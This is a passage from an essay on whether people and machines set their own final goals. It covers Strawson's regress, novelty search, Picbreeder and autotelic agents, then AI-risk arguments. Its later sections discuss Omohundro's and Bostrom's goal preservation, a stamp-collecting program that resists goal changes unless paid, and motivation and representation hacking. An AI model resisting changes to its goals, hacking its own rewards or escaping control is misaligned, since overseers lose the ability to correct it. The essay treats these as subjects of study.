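5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. At some point she must have relied on a standard she had not chosen, or else have chosen one for no reason.
6. So nobody sets a final goal from nothing.

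Suppose Kate chose to become a surgeon because she wanted to help sick people, and she wanted to help them because, as a child, she admired the doctor who treated her brother. She did not choose to admire the doctor. If she had, we could ask what made her think admiring him was a good idea.

Strawson argues that no one can have what he calls true moral responsibility, the kind that would make it at least intelligible that it could be just to send some people to hell and others to heaven for their actions. His reason is that people would have to have made themselves, and nothing can be the cause of itself. Kant accepted the requirement but thought that people meet it, and he wrote of a man's character as something "which he himself creates".

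Compatibilists reject the requirement. They hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, as long as they are not, for example, acting under a threat or a hypnotist's command. By this standard, Kate's goal is her own. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in this sense, but says it is not the kind of responsibility most people believe they have.

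Robert Kane thinks that freedom requires some events to have no determining cause, and he finds them in a person's struggle between duty and desire. Her effort is partly undetermined, so her existing character does not fully explain the result, and the result helps form her character. Strawson asks why she isn't just lucky if the struggle turns out well. The same problem arises with goals. If a random event in Kate's brain tipped her from law to medicine, that wouldn't make medicine more her own choice.

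One might instead say that Kate's self is separate from her character and makes the final decision. Strawson thinks this describes how choosing feels. He imagines someone on the way to buy a cake with his last ten-pound note who meets a charity collector on the steps of the shop. What he does next seems completely up to him, even if he believes his decision will have causes. But a self that decides must also be a certain way to decide as it does, and asking how it came to be that way restarts the regress.

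Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the idea that responsible people must have created themselves. Strawson concedes part of this when he says that people also tend to think full awareness of a choice is enough to make them responsible for it. If common sense is divided, it is a poor basis for requiring people to have chosen their standards, the standards they used to choose those, and so on.

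Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts the argument into a dilemma about values. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they don't, something other than herself changed her. Callard's solution is that the later values explain the earlier ones. A music student's first clumsy attempts to listen make sense in terms of the music lover she is becoming, as a child's babbling makes sense in terms of the language she is learning. This is a plausible account of what the student is doing, but Strawson could still ask why she was embarrassed by her interest in grades when the student next to her wasn't. The answer presumably lies in her temperament and upbringing.

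Callard told Marshall that people are partly responsible for creating themselves. If two children learn to appreciate the same piece of music, she gives more credit to the one who had little talent or leisure and whose family wasn't musical. Strawson would say that this child didn't choose to be persistent any more than they chose their talent or family.

Schmidtz tries to remove the unchosen standard at the end of the series. He starts with the desire to survive, which people do not choose. Bare survival gives them little to live for, so they look for goals that make life worth living. These goals strengthen their will to survive, and eventually they want to survive partly to pursue them. Each goal then has a justification, and the series becomes a circle. This may describe well how a person's goals come to support one another. But a fanatic's goals could support one another just as well,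 and the circle still begins with an instinct that nobody chose.

### Revising a goal without having chosen everything

The regress is a strong argument that a person can't choose her goals without relying on something she was given, but it doesn't show that people can't revise their final goals. Strawson says that people can change themselves in certain respects, and denies only that this makes them ultimately responsible for what they become. A soldier who turns against war has changed his final goal, even if his conscience came from his mother and the change had causes from before he was born.

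The contrast between people and machines needs only this weaker conclusion. If setting a goal required freedom from prior causes, people probably couldn't do it either, and there would be no contrast.

The regress also shows that something in a person came before her new goal and helped to produce it, but that something need not be a goal she is still pursuing. The regress therefore gives only limited support to the view that every new goal serves an older one. Schmidtz compares the desires people start with to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, and mentions boredom as one desire that could play this role. A bored woman may join a choir to fill her evenings and come to care about the singing for its own sake. She may still go to rehearsal years later, when two children and a full-time job leave her no empty evenings to fill.

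## 1991 to 2025: programs that search without an assigned objective

Since the 1990s, computer scientists have written search programs that are rewarded for doing something new or getting better at something, rather than for reaching a result that an engineer has named. An early example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 paper on how to build curiosity and boredom into a learning program.

These programs are relevant to both claims. If a search without a target finds things that a search aimed at them misses, innovation is not always correction toward a goal. If a program can choose or invent its own goals, machines do more than pursue the goals they are assigned.

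### Novelty search

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores its candidate solutions by how near they come to an objective and breeds from the best. This fails when the score points the wrong way. Someone whose fingers are stuck in a woven finger trap gets nowhere by pulling them apart, and has to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, argued that an objective can in this way prevent a program from reaching it. Their alternative, novelty search, leaves the objective out of the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the full method:

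1. Let each candidate act, and record its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the record can be simply the place where it stopped.
2. Measure how far this behaviour lies from its nearest neighbours, counting both the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. Breed altered copies of the candidates with the highest scores.
4. Add a behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold, and start again.

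The score of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)] / *k*

Suppose four robots have stopped 1, 2, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and *k* is 3. A new robot that stops at 2 metres is 0, 0 and 1 metres from its three nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.33. One that stops at 9 metres is 6, 7 and 7 metres from its three and scores 6.67, so the algorithm breeds from that one. Once several of its descendants have also stopped near 9 metres, a new robot that stops there has close neighbours and scores low.

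Lehman and Stanley also tried the method on a simulated two-legged robot. The first robots fell over, and novelty search rewarded those that fell in new ways. Once robots had tried the easy ways of falling, a robot could only do something new by staying upright for a while. The robots bred for novelty walked significantly further than robots bred to walk far.

### Two mazes

The main experiment used a simulated robot with six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that showed the direction of the goal. A small neural network controlled it. In one version, the algorithm scored each network by how close its robot was to the goal when time ran out. In another it scored the networks by novelty, and in a third it gave them random scores. Everything else was the same. Each version had 40 runs on each maze. One evaluation means one robot's attempt.

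| Maze | Score | Runs that solved it | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | not given |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring at random. (A later passage of the paper gives four successes for closeness instead of three, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Both mazes have dead ends that run toward the goal and stop just short of it, and a robot in one of these scores high for closeness. The real route first leads away from the goal, so a search that rewards closeness discards any robot that has only begun to follow it. Novelty search also sends robots into the dead ends, but after a few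 have stopped there, robots that stop somewhere else score higher.

If a goal is broadly defined as anything by which attempts count as better or worse, novelty search has one, because it judges attempts by their novelty. The first claim survives in this form, though with less content than its defenders would probably like. The standard of novelty contains no information about the exit that the program found, so reaching it counted for no more than reaching any other unvisited corner. The experimenters wanted a robot to reach the exit, but they had the program check each robot against their definition of success only to determine when to stop.

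People also decided what counted as different behaviour. Lehman and Stanley recorded where a robot stopped and ignored how it got there because, they explain, reaching a certain place was what mattered. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Under this measure, two robots in opposite corners counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal, so the search missed some of the places that a successful route has to pass through.

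The maze's outer walls also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2. In the empty space outside, a robot can always stop somewhere new by leaving at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about mazes.

This dependence on the designers has limits, because their description of behaviour had to be sensible but not precise. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path, instead of only the last, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into squares and treating all robots in a square alike also made no significant difference, unless the squares were very large. With a four-by-four grid, novelty search took about three times as long but still did far better than searching by closeness.

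People rarely have a fixed description of this kind. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, point out that in most reinforcement learning a designer fixes both the reward and the description of the situation. They argue that in people the two depend on each other. Someone who wants to cross a busy road attends to the pedestrian signal, while someone who wants a taxi attends to which cars are taxis and whether they are free. A woman who only wants to get to a park treats all the routes there as equivalent, until she decides she wants a coffee on the way. If this is right, a person who adopts a new goal also changes what she counts as a difference, whereas novelty search uses the same measure of difference throughout.

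### Breeding pictures

Unlike the maze, Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's research group created, had no endpoint that the experimenters could name in advance. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe it in *Picbreeder* as an online community whose members evolve images, share them and continue evolving one another's. In his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reported seven years of operation, more than 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images.

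A small network draws each image by calculating the brightness of each point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. A user looks at 15 images and picks the ones she likes, and the site shows her 15 more from altered copies of their networks. She can repeat this as often as she wants, then publish the result for other users to start from. People bred recognisable images of butterflies, cars, dolphins and a skull this way.

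Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tested whether the same algorithm could find six of these images again when each was set as a target. They replaced the user's choices with a score for resemblance to the target. They ran the algorithm 20 times per image, with 150 candidates at a time instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

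| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations when matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept these images because they liked them, but scoring images by their resemblance to a skull gives no reason to keep a doughnut. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate results stepping stones. They think that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its stepping stones will resemble it and the harder they will be to recognise in advance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more generally that a fixed objective may limit what a search can achieve.

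Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would make the results worse, because it would penalise the doughnut more severely. They also checked that their own measure could guide a search. When they gave the program the right network structure for the simple pattern, so that it had to find only the strengths of five connections, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

A more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. Picbreeder's users could succeed by finding any interesting image, whereas the program had to find one particular skull. Woolley and Stanley report that users who arrive with a specific image in mind often find the site frustrating, and that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. So the experiment gives good evidence that small steps toward a distant target often fail, for people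 as well as programs. It gives much weaker evidence that people are better at discovery than programs, or that people discover things only when they have no goal.

Researchers have since reproduced Picbreeder images with gradient descent, a method that does have a target. It calculates how to adjust each connection in a network so that the picture comes a little closer to the target. This works well if someone fixes the network's structure first, but the resulting networks are different inside. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a web page about a later version of the site, compares the effects of changing a single connection in networks that draw a skull. In the skull that people bred, one connection opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the skull from gradient descent, such changes usually wreck the picture. How the skull was made may not matter to someone who only wants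 a skull, but it matters a good deal to someone who hopes to develop it into something else.

The users did have a standard, which was whether something appealed to them. But like the art student's wish to make something interesting, that standard explains a choice only if someone can state it beforehand. In one published line of descent, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car, and whoever kept the frog was presumably not trying to correct errors in a car.

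### Programs that choose what to practise

The maze robots did not choose their own goals, since the algorithm selected the robots from outside. An autotelic agent generates and selects its own goals, and it holds one while it acts. Colas and colleagues trace much of this work to Schmidhuber's 1991 papers, including the idea of rewarding a program for learning progress.

A program rewarded for every wrong prediction would get the most reward by watching television static, which it could never learn to predict. A program rewarded for improving its predictions gets nothing from watching static, or from watching a blank wall that it already predicts perfectly. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested applying the same idea to skills, by rewarding the program for getting better at achieving goals.

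Colas and colleagues define a goal in such a program as a compact representation, such as a position, a picture or a sentence, together with a function that measures progress toward the goal. The agent works in a loop.

1. A goal generator supplies possible goals, such as places to which a robot arm could move a block.
2. A goal selector picks one.
3. The agent acts, and the function for that goal scores the result.
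4. The agent uses the score to improve its skill and to update its record of how well it is doing at each goal, which affects what the selector picks next.

This invented example with four goals shows how the selector might work. The table gives the agent's success rate on each goal in an earlier batch of attempts and in the latest one.

| Goal | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the cup | 95% | 95% | 0 |
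| Stack two blocks | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Stack five blocks | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Toss a coin and get heads | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The agent practises stacking two blocks, because that is where its success rate is changing fastest. A simpler selector that looked for goals of medium difficulty would find the coin just as attractive, since the agent succeeds at both half the time, and it might toss coins for ever. (Chance would make the coin's figures wobble in practice, so the agent needs large enough batches to tell luck from learning.)

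Later, the agent stacks two blocks reliably and makes no further progress. Its success rate has risen from 5% to 15% with five blocks and fallen from 95% to 70% with the cup. Which goal it tries next depends on the formula an engineer chose. Many selectors ignore the direction of change, so they would send the agent back to the cup, which has changed by 25 points, to relearn what it had forgotten. A variant by Akakzia and colleagues multiplies the change by the failure rate, which favours goals that the agent is still bad at. The cup then scores 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 and the five blocks score 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, so the agent tries the five blocks.

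Many of these agents also learn from failure through a method called hindsight relabelling. If an agent tries to put a block on the left of a table and it lands on the right, the agent can store the attempt as a success at putting blocks on the right. The potter seems to do something similar when she turns her slumped vase into a bowl, judging a failed result by a standard it meets. But the agent does this to get more practice out of each attempt. It does not come to prefer the right side of the table, whereas the potter may stay interested in bowls.

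### Where the goals come from

Most of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey still choose their goals from a range that engineers fixed. For example, a robot may have many goals to choose from, but all of them are positions on a table. Some agents learn their goals from experience, for instance by training a network on pictures of situations they have met and then aiming for similar pictures that the network generates. Their goals stay close to what they have already seen.

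IMAGINE, a system that Colas and others published in 2020, goes further by using language. It forms new goals by recombining words from goals it has already met. An agent that knows about growing plants and picking up lamps could set itself the goal of growing a lamp. Many of the new goals will be as useless as that, but Colas and colleagues report that the method made the agent explore more and cope better with unfamiliar goals. In the ordinary sense of the word, the agent has invented a goal, since nobody had listed that combination. People supplied the vocabulary and the rules for combining it, as they do for children, though children also make up words.

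Whether an agent chose its goal can also depend on what one counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a program from 2020, picks a setting at the start of each training episode that determines how much weight it gives to the game's rewards and how much to exploration. Its makers described this as a technique for adjusting the rewards, separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues propose counting the setting as a goal and the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent, which makes Agent57 autotelic without any change to its code.

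People make a similar decision about themselves. When a woman is hungry, she would normally say that she wants lunch, because she counts her hunger as part of herself. If a doctor had implanted a device that produced the hunger, she might say that the device was making her want it. So a critic who dismisses a machine's choice of goals because a component made it needs a reason to treat that component as foreign and the woman's appetite as her own. He might point out that engineers can replace the component in Agent57 without disturbing the rest of the program, while a doctor could less easily replace her appetite without disturbing the rest of her.

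### A language model's idea of what is interesting

A program can make steady progress at something pointless. It might learn to stack blocks in one order, then another, then a third, and novelty search can keep finding new spots in an empty field. People would get bored and stop. AM, the mathematics program of the 1970s, had rules for what is interesting, but Lenat had to write them by hand, and it is hard to write rules that cover more than one subject.

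More recently, researchers have used language models, trained on large amounts of text, to judge what people would find interesting. *OMNI* (2023) took this approach, as did *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), by Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues, in which the environments where a program can learn are written as code. Engineers do not have to define "interesting" for these systems, but they still decide to use it as a criterion, and the judgement still comes largely from what people have written.

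*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how good a model's taste is when nobody gives it a target. The researchers rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that takes both images and text as input. In each session, the model either started from random images or continued from one it picked out of a sample of 100 published images. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published an image with a title. When the model could decide when to publish, it did so quickly and ended the session, so the researchers fixed the session length at slightly below the human average. They ran each version six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

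They measured how well the published images covered a list of 1,824 everyday things, how varied the images looked, and how varied a model's captions of them were. Higher scores are better on each measure.

| Who chose | Everyday things | Variety of images | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
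| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model bred recognisable images almost as well as people did, but its images were barely more varied than chance would produce. It published dozens of near-copies of the same fox and the same fishbone, and it repeatedly used the same few images as starting points. The results were worse when it was shown its ten previous steps. In one such run, every image on the top-rated list showed the lid of a drinks can, and the model had given each one five out of five.

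When the researchers gave the model one of 1,000 short personality descriptions at the start of each session, the variety came close to the human level. The variety of captions exceeded the human level, but that figure is misleading because between 10% and 20% of the images in these runs were busy, mostly grey patterns that looked like nothing in particular, and the captioning model described them in many different ways.

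The comparison is also unfair in one respect, because it compares one model with many people. An individual user's choices can be just as narrow. BurnedDirt, a user who published a great deal on the original site, kept to simple shapes and straight lines. If BurnedDirt had made all 2,000 choices, Picbreeder might have looked monotonous too. The improvement with 1,000 personalities suggests that people's advantage came partly from their differences and from having to continue from images that someone else had liked.

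Part of the difference may lie in how individuals choose, since Earle and colleagues noticed that people took bigger leaps than the model between one published image and the next. People and the model both bred a car. The model's line ran from a chrome bird to a driver's seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a roadster, so nearly every image was already related to cars, while the human line passed through a frog. The researchers picked out this one pair of examples, and it would take many more to show a general difference.

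### Games with no further purpose

Children constantly invent goals, such as crossing the living room without touching the carpet because they are pretending it is lava. Researchers who build autotelic agents take this kind of play as their model. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, name exploratory play as one way people acquire so much knowledge. Colas and colleagues cite the view that pursuing imagined goals is the main driver of such play.

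Some of children's play resembles an agent's search for learning progress, as when a child abandons a puzzle once it is easy. But Amir and colleagues doubt that the wish to predict and control one's surroundings can explain all play. They suggest that people also play out of curiosity, to relax or for the pleasure of being absorbed. A boy may cross the lava repeatedly, for example, without getting any better at it.

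The painter who took up etching carried on after it had stopped serving her old goal. An agent with a selector for learning progress, by contrast, stacks two blocks only while its success rate is changing, then moves on. By this comparison, stacking blocks was an instrumental goal all along, and the agent's only lasting aim, so far as it has one, is progress itself.

These programs therefore set their own goals in some senses but not in others. Novelty search hardly does so, since none of its robots chooses a goal. Autotelic agents choose among offered goals, and some programs have an upper level that sets subgoals for a lower one. IMAGINE invents goals within a language that people gave it. Language models can name goals in ordinary words, which gives them a far wider range. But Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) observe in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* that when an agent proposes its own tasks,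 its instructions and construction still constrain what it proposes.

None of these programs revises a final goal. The agent that moves from the cup to the blocks never evaluates whether progress is worth pursuing, and it has no way to choose being good at one thing over being mediocre at forty. A second selector that chose between progress and, say, novelty would also need a rule from an engineer, like the extra mechanism imagined for the homeostat. People didn't choose their curiosity either, but they seem able to act against it. A woman who is curious about her sister's diary, and would learn a lot from it, can put it back unread because she thinks reading it would be wrong. She can also play a piano piece she mastered thirty years ago because she loves it, even though she has nothing left to learn from it.

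## 2008 to 2025: whether a machine could change its final goal

None of the programs described so far can decide that progress or novelty is not worth pursuing. Several writers on the risks of AI have argued that a more intelligent program would be less likely, not more, to change its final goal, because it would predict that the change would make its current goal harder to achieve.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their utility functions, which give every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. A machine that plays both chess and checkers, for instance, has to weigh one game against the other, as Omohundro explained in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013),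 he wrote that a robot that only wants to play chess would resist an attempt to make it want checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. The argument applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will change its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom thinks goal preservation is in a sense more basic than survival. For a program that can copy itself, it may not matter which copy keeps running, as long as that copy has the same goals.

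### The stamp collector

Imagine a program whose utility function counts the stamps in an album. Someone offers to rewrite the program so that it counts coins instead. It predicts the results of each choice:

| Choice | Stamps | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 100 | 0 |
| Switch | 5 | 1,000 |
| Switch and receive 200 stamps | 205 | 1,000 |

The program rejects a plain switch because 5 is less than 100. The thousand coins don't count, since the program evaluates the offer by its current goal, not the one it would have afterwards.

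With the payment, the program expects 5 + 200 = 205 stamps if it switches, so it now accepts. Any payment above 95 stamps would have been enough. But once it counts only coins, it will sell the stamps to buy more coins, so it should have someone lock the album before it switches.

Omohundro gives similar exceptions. A system that has become very poor might let a marketer pay it to start promoting his products. A system that expects its enemies to destroy it might accept a change that preserves some of its goals, just as the stamp collector would prefer 5 stamps to none.

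Bostrom adds other exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trade with it. Other agents may care what its goals are and give it a reason to change them. It may already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also drop part of a complicated utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives much the same exceptions, according to a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank.

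Bostrom also mentions that people who decide to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. Similarly, Kate, the surgeon in Schmidtz's example, chose surgery as a means of settling on a career and then pursued it for its own sake. The stamp-collecting program that takes the payment also chooses a new final goal to serve an old one. If Kate set her own goal, then arguably the program did too, although someone else suggested the coins.

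### What the argument takes for granted

The program in this example has a fixed utility function that controls what it does. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, distinguishes a utility function that engineers write into a program from one that merely describes an agent's preferences. He points out that people and many possible designs, including neural networks, don't have the first kind. An economist might summarise a woman's shopping in a utility function, but she has no reason to protect that summary, and if she stops liking coffee, the economist has to write a new one.

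The program also judges the switch by its present goal. A program that instead chose whatever it predicted would bring it the most reward, including reward after the switch, would count the thousand coins and switch without any payment.

Finally, the program has a clear definition of a stamp. If its goal were unclear, it could not always distinguish a change to the goal from a better explanation of it.

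### What counts as a paper clip

Totschnig attacks the third assumption in the full version of "Fully Autonomous AI", published in 2020. He first considers a simpler objection, that people sometimes change their final goals and that machines should therefore be able to change theirs. Defenders of goal preservation reply that evolution and society have left people with conflicting drives. On this view, a woman who gives up politics for her family never had a truly final goal, whereas engineers can give one to a machine. Totschnig accepts that this is probably true of some people some of the time.

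He mainly argues that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen about Bostrom's imaginary AI, whose final goal is to make paper clips and which converts the whole universe into them. At some point the AI must decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If it decides the object doesn't count, it will stop well before the paper and the people are gone.

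Petersen suggested that engineers might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig answered that technical terms also depend on theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. Suppose someone today inherited instructions that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. She would have to choose between what the writers meant and what they would have meant if they had known modern chemistry. Lawyers have long argued over a similar question about constitutions.

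Bostrom had seen the difficulty. In his 2012 paper, he acknowledges that an agent may have to translate its goal into new terms when its picture of the world changes. In his 2014 book, which Totschnig quotes, he compares this to a scientific revolution and leaves open how the goal could survive it.

The stamp collector would face the same difficulty if every post office closed. If a stamp is anything with a picture and a perforated edge, the program can print its own. If only a post office can issue stamps, the program must buy old ones from other collectors. Trying to preserve its present goal doesn't help the program choose between these definitions, because they differ on what that goal is.

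Totschnig says that an agent that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for all practical purposes, deciding for itself what the goal will be. That seems to overstate the stamp collector's autonomy. The teacher revised her idea of fairness to fit her other commitments. A program with a single goal has no other commitments to guide the reinterpretation, so the result may depend on an accident of how it learned the word "stamp".

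### Whether a goal deserves pursuing

Totschnig's second argument doesn't depend on vague words.

1. A general AI would understand the world, including itself and the nature of goals.
2. It would therefore know that a goal has a claim on an agent only if some value or principle supports it.
3. So it would pursue a goal only if the goal seemed valid in the light of values it recognised.

He thinks the conclusion holds wherever values come from, whether that is the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

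The weak step is from 2 to 3. An agent can know that nothing supports its goal and still pursue it. A father who learns that natural selection explains why he loves his children doesn't usually love them any less, and he may not even ask whether some further principle supports his love.

Bostrom's 2012 paper contains a reply to arguments of this kind. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could go with almost any final goal. One of his examples, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and calling him irrational gives no reason to expect him to change.

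Totschnig could answer that a truly general intelligence would respond to the kind of reasons this man ignores. But that answer makes responding to such reasons part of the definition of "general intelligence", and engineers might build a very capable machine that doesn't respond to them.

The Ethics Blog (2022), in a short discussion of Totschnig's paper, objects that he projects human self-images onto future AI. Totschnig had complained, conversely, that Bostrom and others base their picture of future AI on today's machines. Both complaints have some force, since nobody has a general AI to examine.

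His conclusion also goes further than his opening claim. He sets out to show that a general AI may very well change its final goal, and he ends by calling the fear of a paper-clip AI unfounded. But an AI that may change its goal may also keep it. The opening claim is enough to support his other conclusion, that people can't count on such an AI to stay under their control.

### Agents that settle for less than the best

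In her reply to Totschnig, Dennis rejects part of each side's view. She argues that goal preservation depends on an agent always choosing the best outcome and predicting correctly. Real programs have limited time and memory, so taking a good option quickly may make more sense than searching for the best one.

Suppose the stamp collector accepts the first offer that it expects will leave it with at least 80 stamps, and the first offer it examines is 85 stamps for switching its goal to collecting coins. It expects to have 5 + 85 = 90 stamps, so it accepts, although it would have had 100 by keeping its goal.

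An agent's predictions may also be wrong. Dennis points out that a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. It might therefore change its utility function without foreseeing it. For example, the stamp collector might install an update to its bidding software that overwrites the part that counts stamps.

The mistaken update shows that a goal can change, but not that the agent set a new one. A man who accepts a free bet and becomes addicted to gambling has not chosen gambling as his goal in life. The quick bargain is closer to a decision, because the program knew about the switch and agreed to it. But it agreed for the sake of stamps, and never considered whether stamps or coins were more worth having.

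Unlike Totschnig, Dennis thinks an agent with a fixed utility function, such as her imaginary system that serves humanity, might still be fully autonomous. She agrees with him that values are important to decision-making but asks how engineers could build them in. One existing design for an autonomous weapon has an "ethical governor" that can veto a target under the laws of war. The governor can't change the weapon's goal, but Dennis finds it easy to imagine a similar component that makes a system choose a different utility function.

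Totschnig expects an AI to acquire its values for itself. Dennis suggests that a machine might be fully autonomous even if people imposed its values, and friendly too if they could specify their own values accurately. The daughter raised to run the family firm also got her ambition from other people, but she could examine it and give it up. A machine could not do the same if engineers made its values unchangeable to keep it friendly.

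### Goals that drift

Goals can also change without anyone deciding to change them. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues described four ways a learning machine's goals could change against its makers' wishes.

- **Motivation drift:** The agent's preferences change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms.
- **Representation drift:** The agent's understanding of the world changes, so the same goal applies to different things. Someone who decides that cows are pets may start protecting cows.
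- **Motivation hacking:** The agent deliberately alters its own motivation system so that it is easier to satisfy.
- **Representation hacking:** The agent changes its picture of the world so that its goal only appears to have been met. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

Representation drift is close to what Totschnig says about paper clips. Motivation hacking tests the assumption that an agent judges by its present goal. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that would keep someone in ecstasy for the rest of her life, apart from short breaks to look after her body. She would refuse it if she judged by her present goals, because it would make her stop caring about them, but she would accept it if she judged by the total reward she could expect.

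A machine could avoid this kind of hacking by predicting what each action would do to the world and scoring the result by its current goal. But this takes far more computation than learning which actions have tended to bring reward, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. Herd and colleagues think that preventing motivation hacking is possible in principle but may be prohibitively difficult.

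Motivation drift bears most directly on how people get new goals. Herd and colleagues suggest that when something regularly predicts a reward, people begin to find it rewarding in itself. They use this to explain why a Christian who loses his faith may go on helping the poor. He started because he believed God wanted him to, but he came to value helping in itself. The same process could explain why the painter kept etching after it stopped paying for her paints.

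If they are right, some final goals come from a fairly simple kind of learning that engineers could give to a machine. The machine would then have new goals that nobody assigned. These goals would not correct an error, because etching did not correct a mistake in the painter's wish to paint. The machine would not have reached them by reasoning, but Hume would say that people don't reach their final goals by reasoning either.

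Engineers could prevent motivation drift by fixing the goal permanently, but Herd and colleagues think this makes representation drift more dangerous. If the Christian's only fixed goal had been to obey God, he would have had nothing to guide him once he stopped believing. His attachment to helping people kept his behaviour steady when his beliefs changed.

### Objectives as guesses

In "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019), Deutsch starts instead from the idea that a thinking agent has no fixed goal to protect. He accepts that trying to understand something is a kind of search through a space of ideas far too large to cover completely. A chess engine can narrow its enormous search only because its programmers fixed checkmate as its goal in advance.

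Deutsch argues that the search for understanding has no predetermined objective of this sort. He follows Popper, who denied that there is any criterion for recognising a theory as true or even probably true. Deutsch thinks objectives are ideas like any others, which people create during the search and keep changing and improving. This resembles Popper's schema, in which solving one problem leads to another, except that Deutsch says explicitly that the aims change too.

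Deutsch concludes that programmers can't produce a thinking program by narrowing its search, as they did with chess engines. The program must be able to consider any idea, and must choose among ideas by its own methods and objectives. A program that really thought about chess might improve because it enjoyed the game. It might try to win with an amusing arrangement of the pieces, as grandmasters occasionally do, or borrow an idea from some other interest. It might refuse to show anyone that it could play. A chess engine can't consider these possibilities, and Deutsch says this limitation is what enables it to play.

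He doesn't think that people always use this ability. He believes that for hundreds of thousands of years, human cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that adults wanted only to avoid punishments and gain rewards. He writes that such people had in effect become AIs. He infers this from the extremely slow pace of innovation, which is weak evidence of what anybody wanted. But the claim shows that he doesn't assume people choose their own goals just because they are human.

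He does not think that machines must lack the ability, either. In his view, a computer with enough speed and memory could carry out any computation that a human brain can. The published summary of his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* calls artificial general intelligence inevitable but very hard to achieve, and describes existing AI as its opposite. He holds that a program which chose its own goals would be a person with a person's rights, but he denies that anyone has built one.

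### Quantum gravity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Deutsch on 24 September 2025 what would change his mind. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, which draws on a Business Insider report, Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. His host asked about his favourite book, which Deutsch wrote, and then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford.

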